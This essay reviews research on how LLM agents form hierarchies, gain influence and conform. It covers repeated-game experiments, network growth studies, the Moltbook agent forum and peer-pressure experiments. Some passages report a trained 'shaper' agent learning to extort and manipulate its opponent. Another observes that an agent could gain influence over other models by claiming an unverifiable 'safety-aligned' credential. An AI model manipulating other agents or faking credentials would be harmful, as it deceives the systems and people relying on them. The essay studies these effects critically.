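They began with two ordinary learners that each updated after every 20-round game. In all ten runs of repeated Chicken, one agent ended up yielding to the other, and which one yielded varied from run to run. Unlike Rachum's agents, these saw what both had done in the previous round, so they could have learned to take turns, but no run settled on that. This is probably the closest LLM counterpart to Rachum and colleagues' result, although two agents can form only a dominant-subordinate pair, not a pecking order.

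The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which updated only after five games and was trained to maximise its total payoff over those five. Its opponent still updated after each game, so the shaper could learn how its play changed the opponent's later behaviour. They used the stag hunt as well as Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by cooperating to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone.

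| Repeated game | Two ordinary learners, average each | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, the shaper stopped yielding early in training, which forced the opponent into the subordinate role. The players' combined payoff hardly changed, but the shaper now took the dominant role consistently rather than by chance. In the stag hunt, where the players' interests coincide, shaping helped both.

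The result in the prisoner's dilemma is more extreme than extortion by a fixed rule. The opponent got 0.10 points per round, although it could have secured about 1 by defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. An opponent that went on learning might eventually have stopped cooperating, so the shaper's advantage may have been temporary.

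The shaper received a running count of past outcomes, and its opponent did not. But when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a similar summary, it did not gain the same advantage. The shaper's advantage seems to come from its longer horizon and slower updates, much as the slower population had an advantage in Hilbe's simulation.

An agent may be vulnerable to extortion even if nobody updates its network. LLMs can adapt to what has happened so far in a conversation, an ability called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a small sequence model to adapt to its opponent during a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and then froze its network. A second agent, trained only against this frozen one, learned to extort it.

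When two such extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative. This is consistent with the stalemate between Hilbe's extortioners, which had fixed rules. Weis's agents could adapt to each other's pressure, and each had an interest in making the other cooperate.

Cooperation also emerged without this staged training when agents played half their games against other learners and half against a wide range of fixed strategies. It collapsed into mutual defection when the researchers told the agents at the start what kind of opponent they faced. The agents then did not need to infer an opponent's strategy from its play, so they did not develop the adaptability that made them worth influencing. Information about an opponent, which helped Rachum's agents avoid costly conflict, thus left Weis's agents stuck in mutual defection.

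### Rankings in groups of language models

Experiments with larger groups of LLM agents are harder to interpret, because their designers built in more social structure. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds, mainly with DeepSeek-V3. Agents proposed how to divide the work, decided for themselves what to do, and shared the products. No agent held office or could enforce a proposal. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often the group adopted its proposals.

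Agents that made more proposals had more authority, while how much they communicated and how well they had done so far had no robust effect. This may be partly because an agent that makes more proposals gives others more to adopt. The researchers had also placed twelve of the agents in two family clans from the start, so the division between clans did not emerge entirely on its own. The agents did not undergo reinforcement learning during the simulation, so this process differs from the one in Chicken.

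*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes a "proto-hierarchy" among 9 to 25 agents in sessions of about an hour, with leadership that shifted during the interaction. The system had followers, visible scores and a ranking. The paper raises the possibility that these features produced the hierarchy and proposes a run without visible scores as the next test. An hour is also too short to tell whether the same agents would keep returning to the top.

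Ability may matter more among LLMs than it did among Rachum's identical agents. The thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that the less capable model deferred in 78% of trials, whatever status the experiment assigned it. When the less capable model had the higher status, both models deferred about 75% of the time, so neither ranked above the other. The thesis concludes that language models form status hierarchies only under specific conditions.

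The choice of measure also affects how much hierarchy researchers find. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calculates how much each agent's actions depend on the states of the others. Agents that others depend on more count as leaders, and the rest count as followers. This could reveal influence that doesn't appear in messages, but it requires access to the agents' networks. Because any difference counts, however small, the method will find leaders and followers in almost any group. The 0.55 threshold that Rachum and colleagues used is much harder to meet by chance.

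*Three Notions of “Power”*, a forum post, argues that dominance looks like a simple trick that evolved to spare animals damaging fights, and guesses that more capable agents, including future AI, would not rely on it. Such agents might take turns or negotiate instead. The Gemma agents had enough information to take turns and still settled into fixed roles, but they were very small models and could not talk. A better test would give groups of stronger models lasting identities, a record of who yielded last time and a way to negotiate, and check whether the same agents still end up at the bottom.

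## How some agents become central in a network

In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gained power over its opponent. An agent can also gain power from its position in a network, when many others contact it, listen to it or pass work through it. An agent that already has many contacts may attract more because of them, a process known as preferential attachment.

### How a small lead grows

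Suppose two equally good translation agents, A and B, have one client each. New clients arrive one at a time and choose between the agents with probability proportional to the number of clients each already has. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses A, the next newcomer chooses A with probability 2/3. If that one also chooses A, the probability rises to 3/4.

After ten newcomers, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so one of the agents attracts at least nine of the ten about 36% of the time. If each newcomer chose by tossing a fair coin instead, this would happen about 2% of the time. Someone who saw only the final count might mistake the leader's early luck for greater skill at translation.

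This rule makes lopsided results common, but it does not favour A over B in advance. If A came out ahead in nearly every run, something else would have to be helping it, such as better work or a name that clients prefer.

Centrality measures how prominent an agent is in a network of exchanges. The simplest version counts how many other agents contact it. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives more weight to contacts from prominent agents. Different versions can pick out different agents as central.

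The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a group shares something. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything:

Gini = average gap between two randomly drawn members ÷ (2 × group average)

Suppose four agents have 1, 1, 1 and 7 clients, an average of 2.5. If two agents are drawn at random, and the same agent can be drawn twice, their client counts differ by 6 in 6 of the 16 possible cases and are equal in the other 10. The average gap is therefore 2.25. The Gini coefficient is this gap divided by twice the average number of clients, or 2.25 ÷ 5 = 0.45.

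### Agents that choose their partners

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let LLM agents build a network while working on one of two tasks. In the question-answering task, each agent has one of five snippets from a book, and the answer may be in another agent's snippet. In the debate task, the snippets relate to an open question, such as whether language apps can make someone fluent, and a separate model scores the agents' answers.

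The network starts with four unconnected agents and grows for 100 steps. In a quarter of the steps, on average, a newcomer contacts three existing agents. In another quarter, three existing agents contact a newcomer, and in the remaining half, existing agents make three contacts among themselves. These settings would produce about 54 agents, not the 100 mentioned in the abstract.

In each contact, a source agent writes a paragraph to persuade a target agent to work with it. The target accepts or declines, and decides how much text, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to give the source. Zhang and Krishnamurthy sort the agents into two types by model or role. They measure each type's influence as its outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication, so a central type is one that gets more attention from others than it gives them.

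To predict how the network will grow, they first estimate the strength of each possible link from how well the source's information matches what the target needs. This calculation imitates the attention mechanism inside LLMs. They average the estimates for each pairing of types and use them to track a type's share of all communication:

new share = old share + (share of this step's communication − old share) ÷ (steps so far + 1)

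Each step moves the share less than the one before. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that the share settles at a single value if a type's current share does not feed back too strongly into its future share. Early luck then eventually stops affecting the share, unlike in the example of the two translators. Over 100 steps, the predictions were off by about 10% on average for a pair of GPT models and 11% for a pair of Gemini models.

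When the two types differed only in their model, the stronger model usually became more central. GPT-4.1 outranked GPT-4.1-mini, for example, and Llama-3.3-70B outranked Llama-3.1-8B. Commercial models also generally outranked open models from other families.

Roles could reverse this order. "Explainers" became more central than "verifiers", and "proponents" in a debate more central than "opponents", even when all of them ran on the same model. Agents in the favored roles generally remained more central even when they ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and their counterparts ran on the stronger Gemini-3.5-Flash. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of senior positions.

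That name may be too strong. A verifier's job is to receive and check claims, so a good one might well receive more than it sends and score low on this measure of influence. Also, the weaker model ranked highest only where the researchers had written roles that favoured it, so the hierarchy was partly assigned.

### What central agents do to accuracy

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the finished networks and ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions. When the central agents were reliable, the share of agents with correct answers rose and the share making false claims fell. When the central agents were unreliable, the opposite happened. False claims also spread further when they started with a central agent than with one at the edge of the network. All the agents in this test ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash, so the test compares roles rather than strong and weak models.

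In another test, the researchers weakened the links from the central role to the other role. Accuracy rose modestly when the central role was less reliable and gradually fell when it was more reliable. Reducing the central role's influence can therefore make a network's answers worse, so a designer would need to know which agents are reliable before deciding whether to reduce it.

### What the protocol supplies

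Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe the networks as the work of agents that choose their collaborators autonomously. But the agents do not choose from the whole network. An administrator program decides which agents meet, and it picks existing agents in two stages. It first picks a type, with this probability:

chance of picking a type = (its past communication + 1.5 × its number of agents) ÷ (the same sum for both types)

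The administrator then picks an agent of that type at random. Under the default settings, past communication makes up about 80% of the weight. If a type has half the agents but has sent 70% of the communication so far, the administrator picks that type as the source about 66% of the time.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which type gets the next contact | The protocol, favouring the type with more past communication |
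| Which agent of that type | The protocol, at random |
| What the source's pitch says | The source agent |
| Whether to accept, and how much to grant | The target agent |
| How much communication each step adds in total | The protocol, which always adds the same amount |

The agents cannot choose each other by popularity, because their prompts do not show how many links another agent has. A target sees the source's name, role, model, snippet and pitch. Strict preferential attachment therefore comes from the protocol, and the agents add a preference for certain models or roles.

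That preference still matters because the protocol treats the two types alike, so it could not by itself consistently put GPT-4.1 ahead of GPT-4.1-mini. But the target can see which model the source runs on, so it may be favouring GPT-4.1 for its name rather than for a better pitch.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that every target grants one type 1.5 times as much communication as the other. If the administrator picked both types equally often, the favoured type would send about 55% of all communication. Under the actual rule, it would send about 62%. In this example, the agents' preference determines which type leads, and the protocol more than doubles that type's margin above 50%.

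Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that both visibility and the agents' decisions shape the hierarchy. They defend the rule by saying that agents in realistic networks cannot see everyone, and that showing every agent to every other would use a lot of resources and produce redundant messages. This is a good reason to show each agent only a few candidates, but not to favour the prominent type, since a random sample of the same size would avoid the same problems. A better defence is that real platforms often promote what is already popular.

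The paper compares its networks with a purely random one, which lacks both the administrator's rule and the agents' preferences. Separating the effects of the two would require a run in which the administrator ignored past communication, but the paper reports none. The formula already allows such a run, because replacing 1.5 with a very large number makes past communication irrelevant.

### Attention on Moltbook

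Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote while people watched. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts from its first twelve days. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.992. Posting was much more even, with a coefficient of 0.601. Upvotes were still unevenly distributed after removing the top 1% of accounts, with a coefficient of 0.786.

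Attention also flowed mostly one way. Price and colleagues drew a link from one account to another if the first had commented on the second's post, and found that only about 1% of links were reciprocated. The true figure may be higher, because the site returned at most 100 comments per post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found 1.09% in a larger dataset, compared with 20–30% in typical human social networks.

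The measured concentration depends on what researchers count. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) counted incoming comments and replies instead of upvotes. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of them, which is very unequal but much less concentrated than upvotes, 97% of which went to the top 1%.

Some of the upvotes may not reflect agents' judgements. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. Accounts that only voted could explain part of this gap. But Li cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents and that a simple script could register more.

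Accounts that started posting early received far more upvotes than those that started late. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1. Price and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with preferential attachment, but they point out that early accounts had more time to collect votes and may also have had more skilled operators, help from the platform or less competition.

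The platform gave some posts a lasting advantage. Zenity Labs reports in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* that some posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" list for more than 17 days. The standard instructions told agents to fetch that list regularly, so they kept seeing the same posts. An ordinary new post in the main forum dropped out of the 15 newest within a minute. As in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's protocol, a rule outside the agents helped determine what they saw.

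Li's data suggest that popularity mattered less for comments. One agent's first comment to another was on a new post with fewer than 10 upvotes in 85.9% of cases, and on a trending post in only 0.5%. However, a few very active accounts that targeted such new posts may have inflated the first figure.

### Leaders, factions and the people behind them

Some writers describe Moltbook as a society with leaders. Athni (2026), in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, says that an agent called Shellraiser became a dominant leader, that KingMolt competed for influence, and that other agents took subordinate roles in factions. Athni adds that human tampering may have produced all this. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, identify a small group of "key opinion leaders" in a sample of 3,050 posts but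 do not test whether people were directing those agents.

The network data give these descriptions limited support. Shellraiser ranks fourth in Price and colleagues' list of "authorities", accounts whose posts attract comments from the most active commenters. KingMolt appears only among the top "hubs", which comment widely on other accounts' posts. Neither is in the top 20 by PageRank. Even a high rank would show only that an agent received attention, not that other agents complied with it.

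Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent at set intervals to check the site, so Li expected agents to post regularly when left alone and irregularly when people prompted them. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Scores below 0.5 were treated as signs of autonomy and scores above 1 as signs of human prompting.

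Li then traced each of six viral themes to the first agent that posted about it. The first posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the middle range. The agents behind the other two themes, a secret language and talk of "my human", had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

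The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. None of the four classifiable agents was clearly autonomous, but because only 26.5% of all classifiable agents were, a random group of four would include none about 29% of the time. The first agent to use a keyword also may not be the one that made the theme popular.

The timing measure also has problems. OpenClaw schedules an agent's visits but not its posts. An agent that posted at random on one visit in ten would score about 0.95 in the long run, well outside Li's autonomous range, even with no human prompting. A person who scheduled posts at regular intervals would look autonomous. Li acknowledges this second possibility, and also that there were no posts of known origin to check the method against.

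Li's main validation comes from a 44-hour outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the outage could make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.5, and Li does not mention removing the outage from the calculation.

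There are still good reasons to suspect human involvement. Agents that posted irregularly scored higher on Li's markers of promotional and assigned content, and their owners more often had Twitter accounts with no followers. Zenity Labs confirmed that an owner can dictate a post word for word or run many agents at once. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI rather than a self-organising society. The origin of most of the viral themes remains uncertain, so the claims that leaders and factions emerged spontaneously also lack firm support.

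Li's evidence of automated posting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the collection, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator was running a script. Two of the four accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, are among Price and colleagues' top 20 hubs. A single person may therefore have produced at least part of what looks like a division of roles among agents.

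### Intellectual elites

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of hidden operators. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All agents in a group had the same model, prompt and tools. The researchers varied which agents could communicate with each other, using layouts that included chains, stars with one agent at the centre, and fully connected groups.

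Venkatesh and Cui recorded more than 1.5 million interactions and traced how one agent's claim led others to delegate work, revise the claim, contradict it or merge it with other claims. They call everything that follows from one initial claim a cascade. Claims that had already attracted activity were more likely to attract more, and agents whose claims attracted activity early tended to remain central. In the largest groups, the most active 10% of participating agents did up to about 34% of the work. The researchers call these agents intellectual elites, although the term describes how much they contributed, not how well they reasoned.

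This concentration seems to hurt performance. In large groups, agents kept splitting up tasks and contradicting one another but merged relatively few of the results, and 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. When the researchers made agents merge their work once too many branches had built up, the top agents' share of the work fell and success rates rose by 2% to 12% in relative terms.

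Venkatesh and Cui also report that the sizes of cascades follow a truncated power law:

frequency of size x ∝ x^(−α) × e^(−x/c)

The first factor makes large cascades rarer at a steady rate. With α = 2.22, the researchers' estimate for total activity, each doubling in size makes a cascade about 4.7 times rarer. The second factor further reduces the frequency of cascades much larger than the cutoff c. Different curves can look very similar, so the researchers compared the fit of this truncated power law with those of a log-normal curve and a power law without a cutoff. They report that the truncated power law fits significantly better in every case.

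The large sample makes it fairly safe to say that a few cascades are far bigger than the rest, but the evidence that cascade sizes follow this particular curve is less convincing. The largest merge combined only 33 claims, so there is a narrow range of sizes over which to compare curves. For contradictions, the reported log-likelihood ratio in favour of a cutoff is only 0.9, with a p-value of 0.020. The standard test for adding one parameter to a curve would give that ratio a p-value of about 0.18, which is not significant.

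The estimates of α raise a more serious doubt. According to the text, they stay between 2 and 3, but the detailed results range from 1.82 to 3.07. The differences between layouts are identical for every task and type of event. Moving from a chain to a star, for instance, lowers α by exactly 0.16 in all 16 comparisons. Separate fits to noisy data would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

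The finding that a few agents do much of the work does not depend on the power law, but the layouts may explain some of the concentration. An agent at the centre of a star will handle more than its share because of its position. Fully connected groups are a better test of whether concentration emerges from the agents' interactions, because no agent starts in a better position. Venkatesh and Cui found that activity attracted further activity more strongly in these groups than in chains or trees. Even there, some claims may have drawn more work because they mattered more to the task, rather than because other agents had already worked on them.

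## Which agents other agents believe

Being prominent in a network is different from being believed. One agent influences another if its answer changes the other's. Researchers usually measure this by asking an agent a question, showing it its peers' answers, and asking again.

### Counting changed answers

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, did this with four small open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, each model read the answers of six invented peers, who gave no reasons, and then gave a final answer. The researchers counted two kinds of change:

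harmful revision rate = right answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were right at first

beneficial revision rate = wrong answers that became right ÷ answers that were wrong at first

In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The harmful rate was 15.6% and the beneficial rate 32.7%. The harmful rate rose to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, while the beneficial rate rose only to 51.5% when all six gave the right one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

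Part of this gap arises because the baseline already favours the right answer. Making the group unanimously right adds three votes to that answer, while making it unanimously wrong removes three and gives six to a wrong answer. The two rates also cover different questions, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder.

A fairer comparison uses only the questions that models first got wrong. Models switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time when the peers agreed on a wrong answer, and just over half the time when they agreed on the right one. The first figure is probably too low, because some models had already chosen the peers' wrong answer and could not switch to it. Some asymmetry therefore remains, but the fivefold difference that Qu and colleagues report depends heavily on their baseline.

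A model may also change its answer just because it is asked again. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Before tracing where influence came from, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each agent with one that gets the same amount of computation but sees no peers.

### Better information or fitting in

An agent may follow others because they might know better, which social psychologists call informational conformity, or to fit in, which they call normative conformity. The two can look identical to an observer.

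In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated normative from informational conformity by asking a model whether a group should display an apple or a banana, a question with no right answer. In the prompt, they gave the model a preference for one fruit, told it that its peers preferred the other, and asked it to vote. The vote was secret in one version and public in another. Making the vote public adds no information about the fruit, so any extra conformity is normative.

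Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 did not, but it did when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review. To test informational conformity, the researchers told the models that their peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Every model then conformed more except Llama-3.1-8B, which showed neither kind of conformity.

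Uncertainty also makes a model more likely to give way. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to measure consistency. A simulated user then suggested a different answer. On economics questions, models switched in 10.1% of cases on average if they had always given the same answer, and in 37.6% if their answers had varied. The pressure came from a user rather than from other agents, but the result suggests that some conformity is a response to uncertainty.

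Following others can be reasonable for each agent and still mislead the group, because agreement among agents that copy one another is not independent evidence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents running on 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs after reading the lyrics. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the most recommended songs listed first. For every model, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did.

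More capable models were less prone to this. GPT-5's recommendations moved away from independent judgement about as much as people's did in an earlier experiment with real music, while Gemma 3 4B's moved more than eight times as far. The comparison is rough because the human experiment differed in several ways.

### Experts, group members and credentials

Agents also give some sources more weight than others. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions, 300 from each of three datasets. In the prompt, they told the models that a number of experts, friends or other LLMs had all given the same answer, which was right half the time.

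When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer, these were the shares of cases in which the models gave that answer:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. The models missed about 11% of the reading questions on their own, so nine LLMs added roughly 5 percentage points to the error rate and nine experts added roughly 25. Friends, who are also human, had about as little influence as LLMs, so the models seem to have responded to expertise rather than to whether a source was human.

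A single expert had much less effect. When one expert and one LLM disagreed, the models changed about 7% of their answers on the reading and reasoning questions, though more than 90% of those changes were toward the expert's answer.

A shared identity can also make a source more persuasive. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models answered questions from nine tasks after seeing the answers of seven invented peers. The researchers tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly alone, and measured how often it adopted the peers' wrong answer. The prompt assigned the model and its peers to groups, which were AI or human, different model families, or simply "Blue" or "Green".

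| Who gave the wrong answer | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven peers without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven members of the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Seven members of the other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Six of its own group, while one outsider was right | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Six of the other group, while one of its own was right | 5.2% | 3.9% |

The most surprising result is in the fourth row, where a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to side with its own group's mistake. In people, a single correct dissenter usually makes others less likely to follow the majority. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the differences between groups, but reasoning takes more compute, so some deployments may skip it.

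Credentials had a larger effect than group membership. When the prompt described the seven peers as "safety-aligned", conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%, and when it described them as lacking that credential, conformity fell to 6.2%. The models could not check the credential, so any agent that can write its own description could gain influence by claiming one.

The rates in these studies depend heavily on the set-up. When its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but no more than 16.9% in Soffer and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Qu and colleagues kept the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider, while Soffer and colleagues asked the question afresh. A request to reconsider may itself imply that the first answer was wrong. Comparisons between labels within one study are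 therefore more reliable than comparisons of rates between studies.

Rank can affect agents even when they are copies of the same model. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated film reviews, one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". The junior moved toward the senior's rating in 59% of trials, while the senior moved toward the junior's in 24%.

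Part of the advantage of high status may come from deferring less to other agents. In the thesis's trials with unequal models, status affected only the stronger model, which deferred less when it ranked higher. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found a similar pattern in discussions between agents, where those in authoritative roles kept their positions and the others adjusted theirs.

Rank seems to have a smaller effect in open-ended conversation. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) used six models to simulate pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. The higher-status agent persuaded the other more often in every model, but only by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

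### How a shirt colour can confer status

Expertise has some bearing on whether an answer is right, but a trait that has none can also become a mark of status. The sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway's status construction theory describes how this happens among people. If people repeatedly see those with a certain trait take the lead, they may come to expect leadership from anyone with that trait, and they carry that expectation into new groups.

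Bito and colleagues tested the first step of this process with shirt colours. They gave each model a record of past meetings in which an agent in a green shirt spoke first, others supported it and its proposal won. In a separate test, four of the six models had followed an agent with this kind of record more readily than an unknown one. In the shirt-colour test, a different agent that had not taken part in those meetings wore either green or yellow and argued for the fruit that the model did not prefer.

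Three of the six models followed the newcomer more often when it wore green, one followed it less often, and two never followed it. This is weak evidence that models favour green, because if each of the four models that followed the newcomer had been equally likely to favour either colour, at least three would have favoured green 31% of the time.

Even if models reliably preferred green, they might have taken the colour as the sign of a team rather than of status, because one of the agents that supported the winning proposal also wore green. This is plausible because Soffer and colleagues found that models responded strongly to the equally meaningless labels "Blue" and "Green". The shirt test also took place within a single prompt, so it does not show that agents would carry the association into other groups, as the theory requires.

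### Stereotypes among identical agents

Agents can also form expectations about one another from their shared history. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated workplaces in which all agents ran on the same model, had the same instructions and went by numbers instead of names. In each episode, every agent received a random job, such as data scientist or janitor, and had an 80% chance of succeeding at it. The system announced the results, and the agents discussed them.

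In some runs, a boss agent then took over and assigned jobs based on what had happened so far. Every agent still had an 80% chance of success at every job, so no agent was better suited to a job than another.

At the end of each phase, the agents wrote assessments of one another, and a separate LLM turned these into lists of which agents suited which jobs. Guo and Xu calculated several measures from the lists, including this one:

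role stereotyping index = (highest category score ÷ total score) × ln(number of categories)

The study sorted jobs into four categories by how warm and how competent people tend to consider the workers. The index is about 0.35 if the scores are even across the four categories and 1.39 if they all fall into one. It averaged about 0.7 with random assignment and 0.9 with a boss, which means the top category's share rose from about 50% to 65%. Agents also agreed more in their assessments when there was a boss.

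The stereotypes about numbered agents must have formed within each run, probably from chance events, because the links between numbers and jobs nearly disappeared when Guo and Xu combined all the runs. But when they replaced the numbers with names, ages and descriptions of appearance, some links persisted across runs, as one would expect if the models had learned them in training.

However, the index can be high without much prejudice. An agent given four random jobs will, on average, have 53% of them in its most frequent category. Peers that only remembered which jobs each agent had done could produce an index of about 0.7 after four episodes, although the jobs would even out over more episodes.

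The higher index under a boss may also partly reflect how the boss assigns jobs, rather than a stronger bias among the peers. A boss that keeps giving an agent the same job gives that agent's peers more examples of it doing that job and fewer of it doing anything else. Guo and Xu also had an LLM look for stereotypes in the logs, but it found them in 98% to 100% of runs both with and without a boss, so the rate could hardly have increased.

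The boss's behaviour is better evidence of a problem. It matched particular agents with particular jobs for no good reason, which made it less likely that anyone would discover that the other agents could do those jobs equally well.

### When authority makes no difference

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence that agents defer to authority. In the study, groups of 20 agents discussed policies such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 agents private objections and the other four genuine support. The 100 scenarios covered five levels of authority, from a casual remark by a few peers to an order from the top.

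Averaged over eight models, 80% to 88% of objectors conformed in public at every level of authority, with the highest rate at the weakest level. Speaking out did little to change this. When an agent openly objected and asked whether it was alone, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of GPT-4o's scenarios, but in at most 26% of any other model's. Someone who read only the discussion would usually have seen broad acceptance of a policy that most of the agents opposed.

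Some of the conflict with the other studies comes from how conformity was measured. Bajaj and Tiganj counted how often a model gave the same answer as its sources. YS used keywords to score public statements and counted an objector as conforming unless its statements were negative overall, so a neutral remark counted as much as praise. Greater authority could have made agents more enthusiastic without changing this score. But measured conformity did vary by topic, from 78% in political scenarios to 96% in those about social relationships, so an equally large effect of authority should have been visible.

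The labels explain more. Bajaj and Tiganj kept each question the same and changed only the source, whereas YS used a different set of 20 scenarios for each level of authority. The levels were also less distinct than they sound. The instructions for generating the scenarios required dissent to carry a social penalty at every level, so even a casual remark came with considerable pressure to agree.

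The task also matters, because an expert's answer to a factual question is evidence about the right answer, while an executive's order is not evidence that a policy is good. YS's agents also had instructions to fit in, which would encourage them to conform regardless of who supported the policy. Removing those instructions lowered average conformity from 85% to 73%, but YS does not give results by level of authority for that version.

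Other findings support this explanation. *Belief in Authority* found that roles based on expertise or admiration influenced agents more than roles based on formal rank. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested four levels of expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions and found a hierarchy in how much models deferred to each level. Both results suggest that agents distinguish between sources when the sources' knowledge is relevant.

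Formal rank also seems to add little when a group already agrees. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer a title such as "team leader", the harmful revision rate rose by 5 points if the peers were split, but by only 2 if they all gave the same wrong answer. In another test with six peers, those with titles gave one answer and those without gave the opposite. Models followed the titled peers about 30 points more often when there were five of them than when there was one, but their larger share of the group could explain much of that increase.

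The difference in task and the weak contrast between levels of authority therefore seem to explain most of the conflict, and the scoring explains some of the rest. Agents give more weight to experts on factual questions, but formal authority may add little when they are trying to fit in with a group that appears to agree. A direct test would remove the instructions to fit in, change only who supports the policy within each scenario, and score how strongly each agent supports or opposes the policy.

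## Bargaining between unequal agents

An agent with no rank and no followers can still get more than its counterpart by bargaining better. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $30 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they divide the $40 gain. The principal whose agent bargains less well may therefore get a small share of the gain from a deal that is still worth making, which makes the disadvantage hard to notice.

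### From the opening offer to the closed deal

An opening offer matters most when the two sides then split the difference. The $65 that Celine got for her bike was halfway between the two agents' opening prices. If her agent had opened at $85 instead of $75 and they had still split the difference, she would have got $70. Also in Anthropic's market, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $35 when the weaker Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and competing buyers bid the price up by $5, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down by $5. The difference in opening prices therefore accounts for $20 of the $30 gap, and the bidding and haggling for the other $10.

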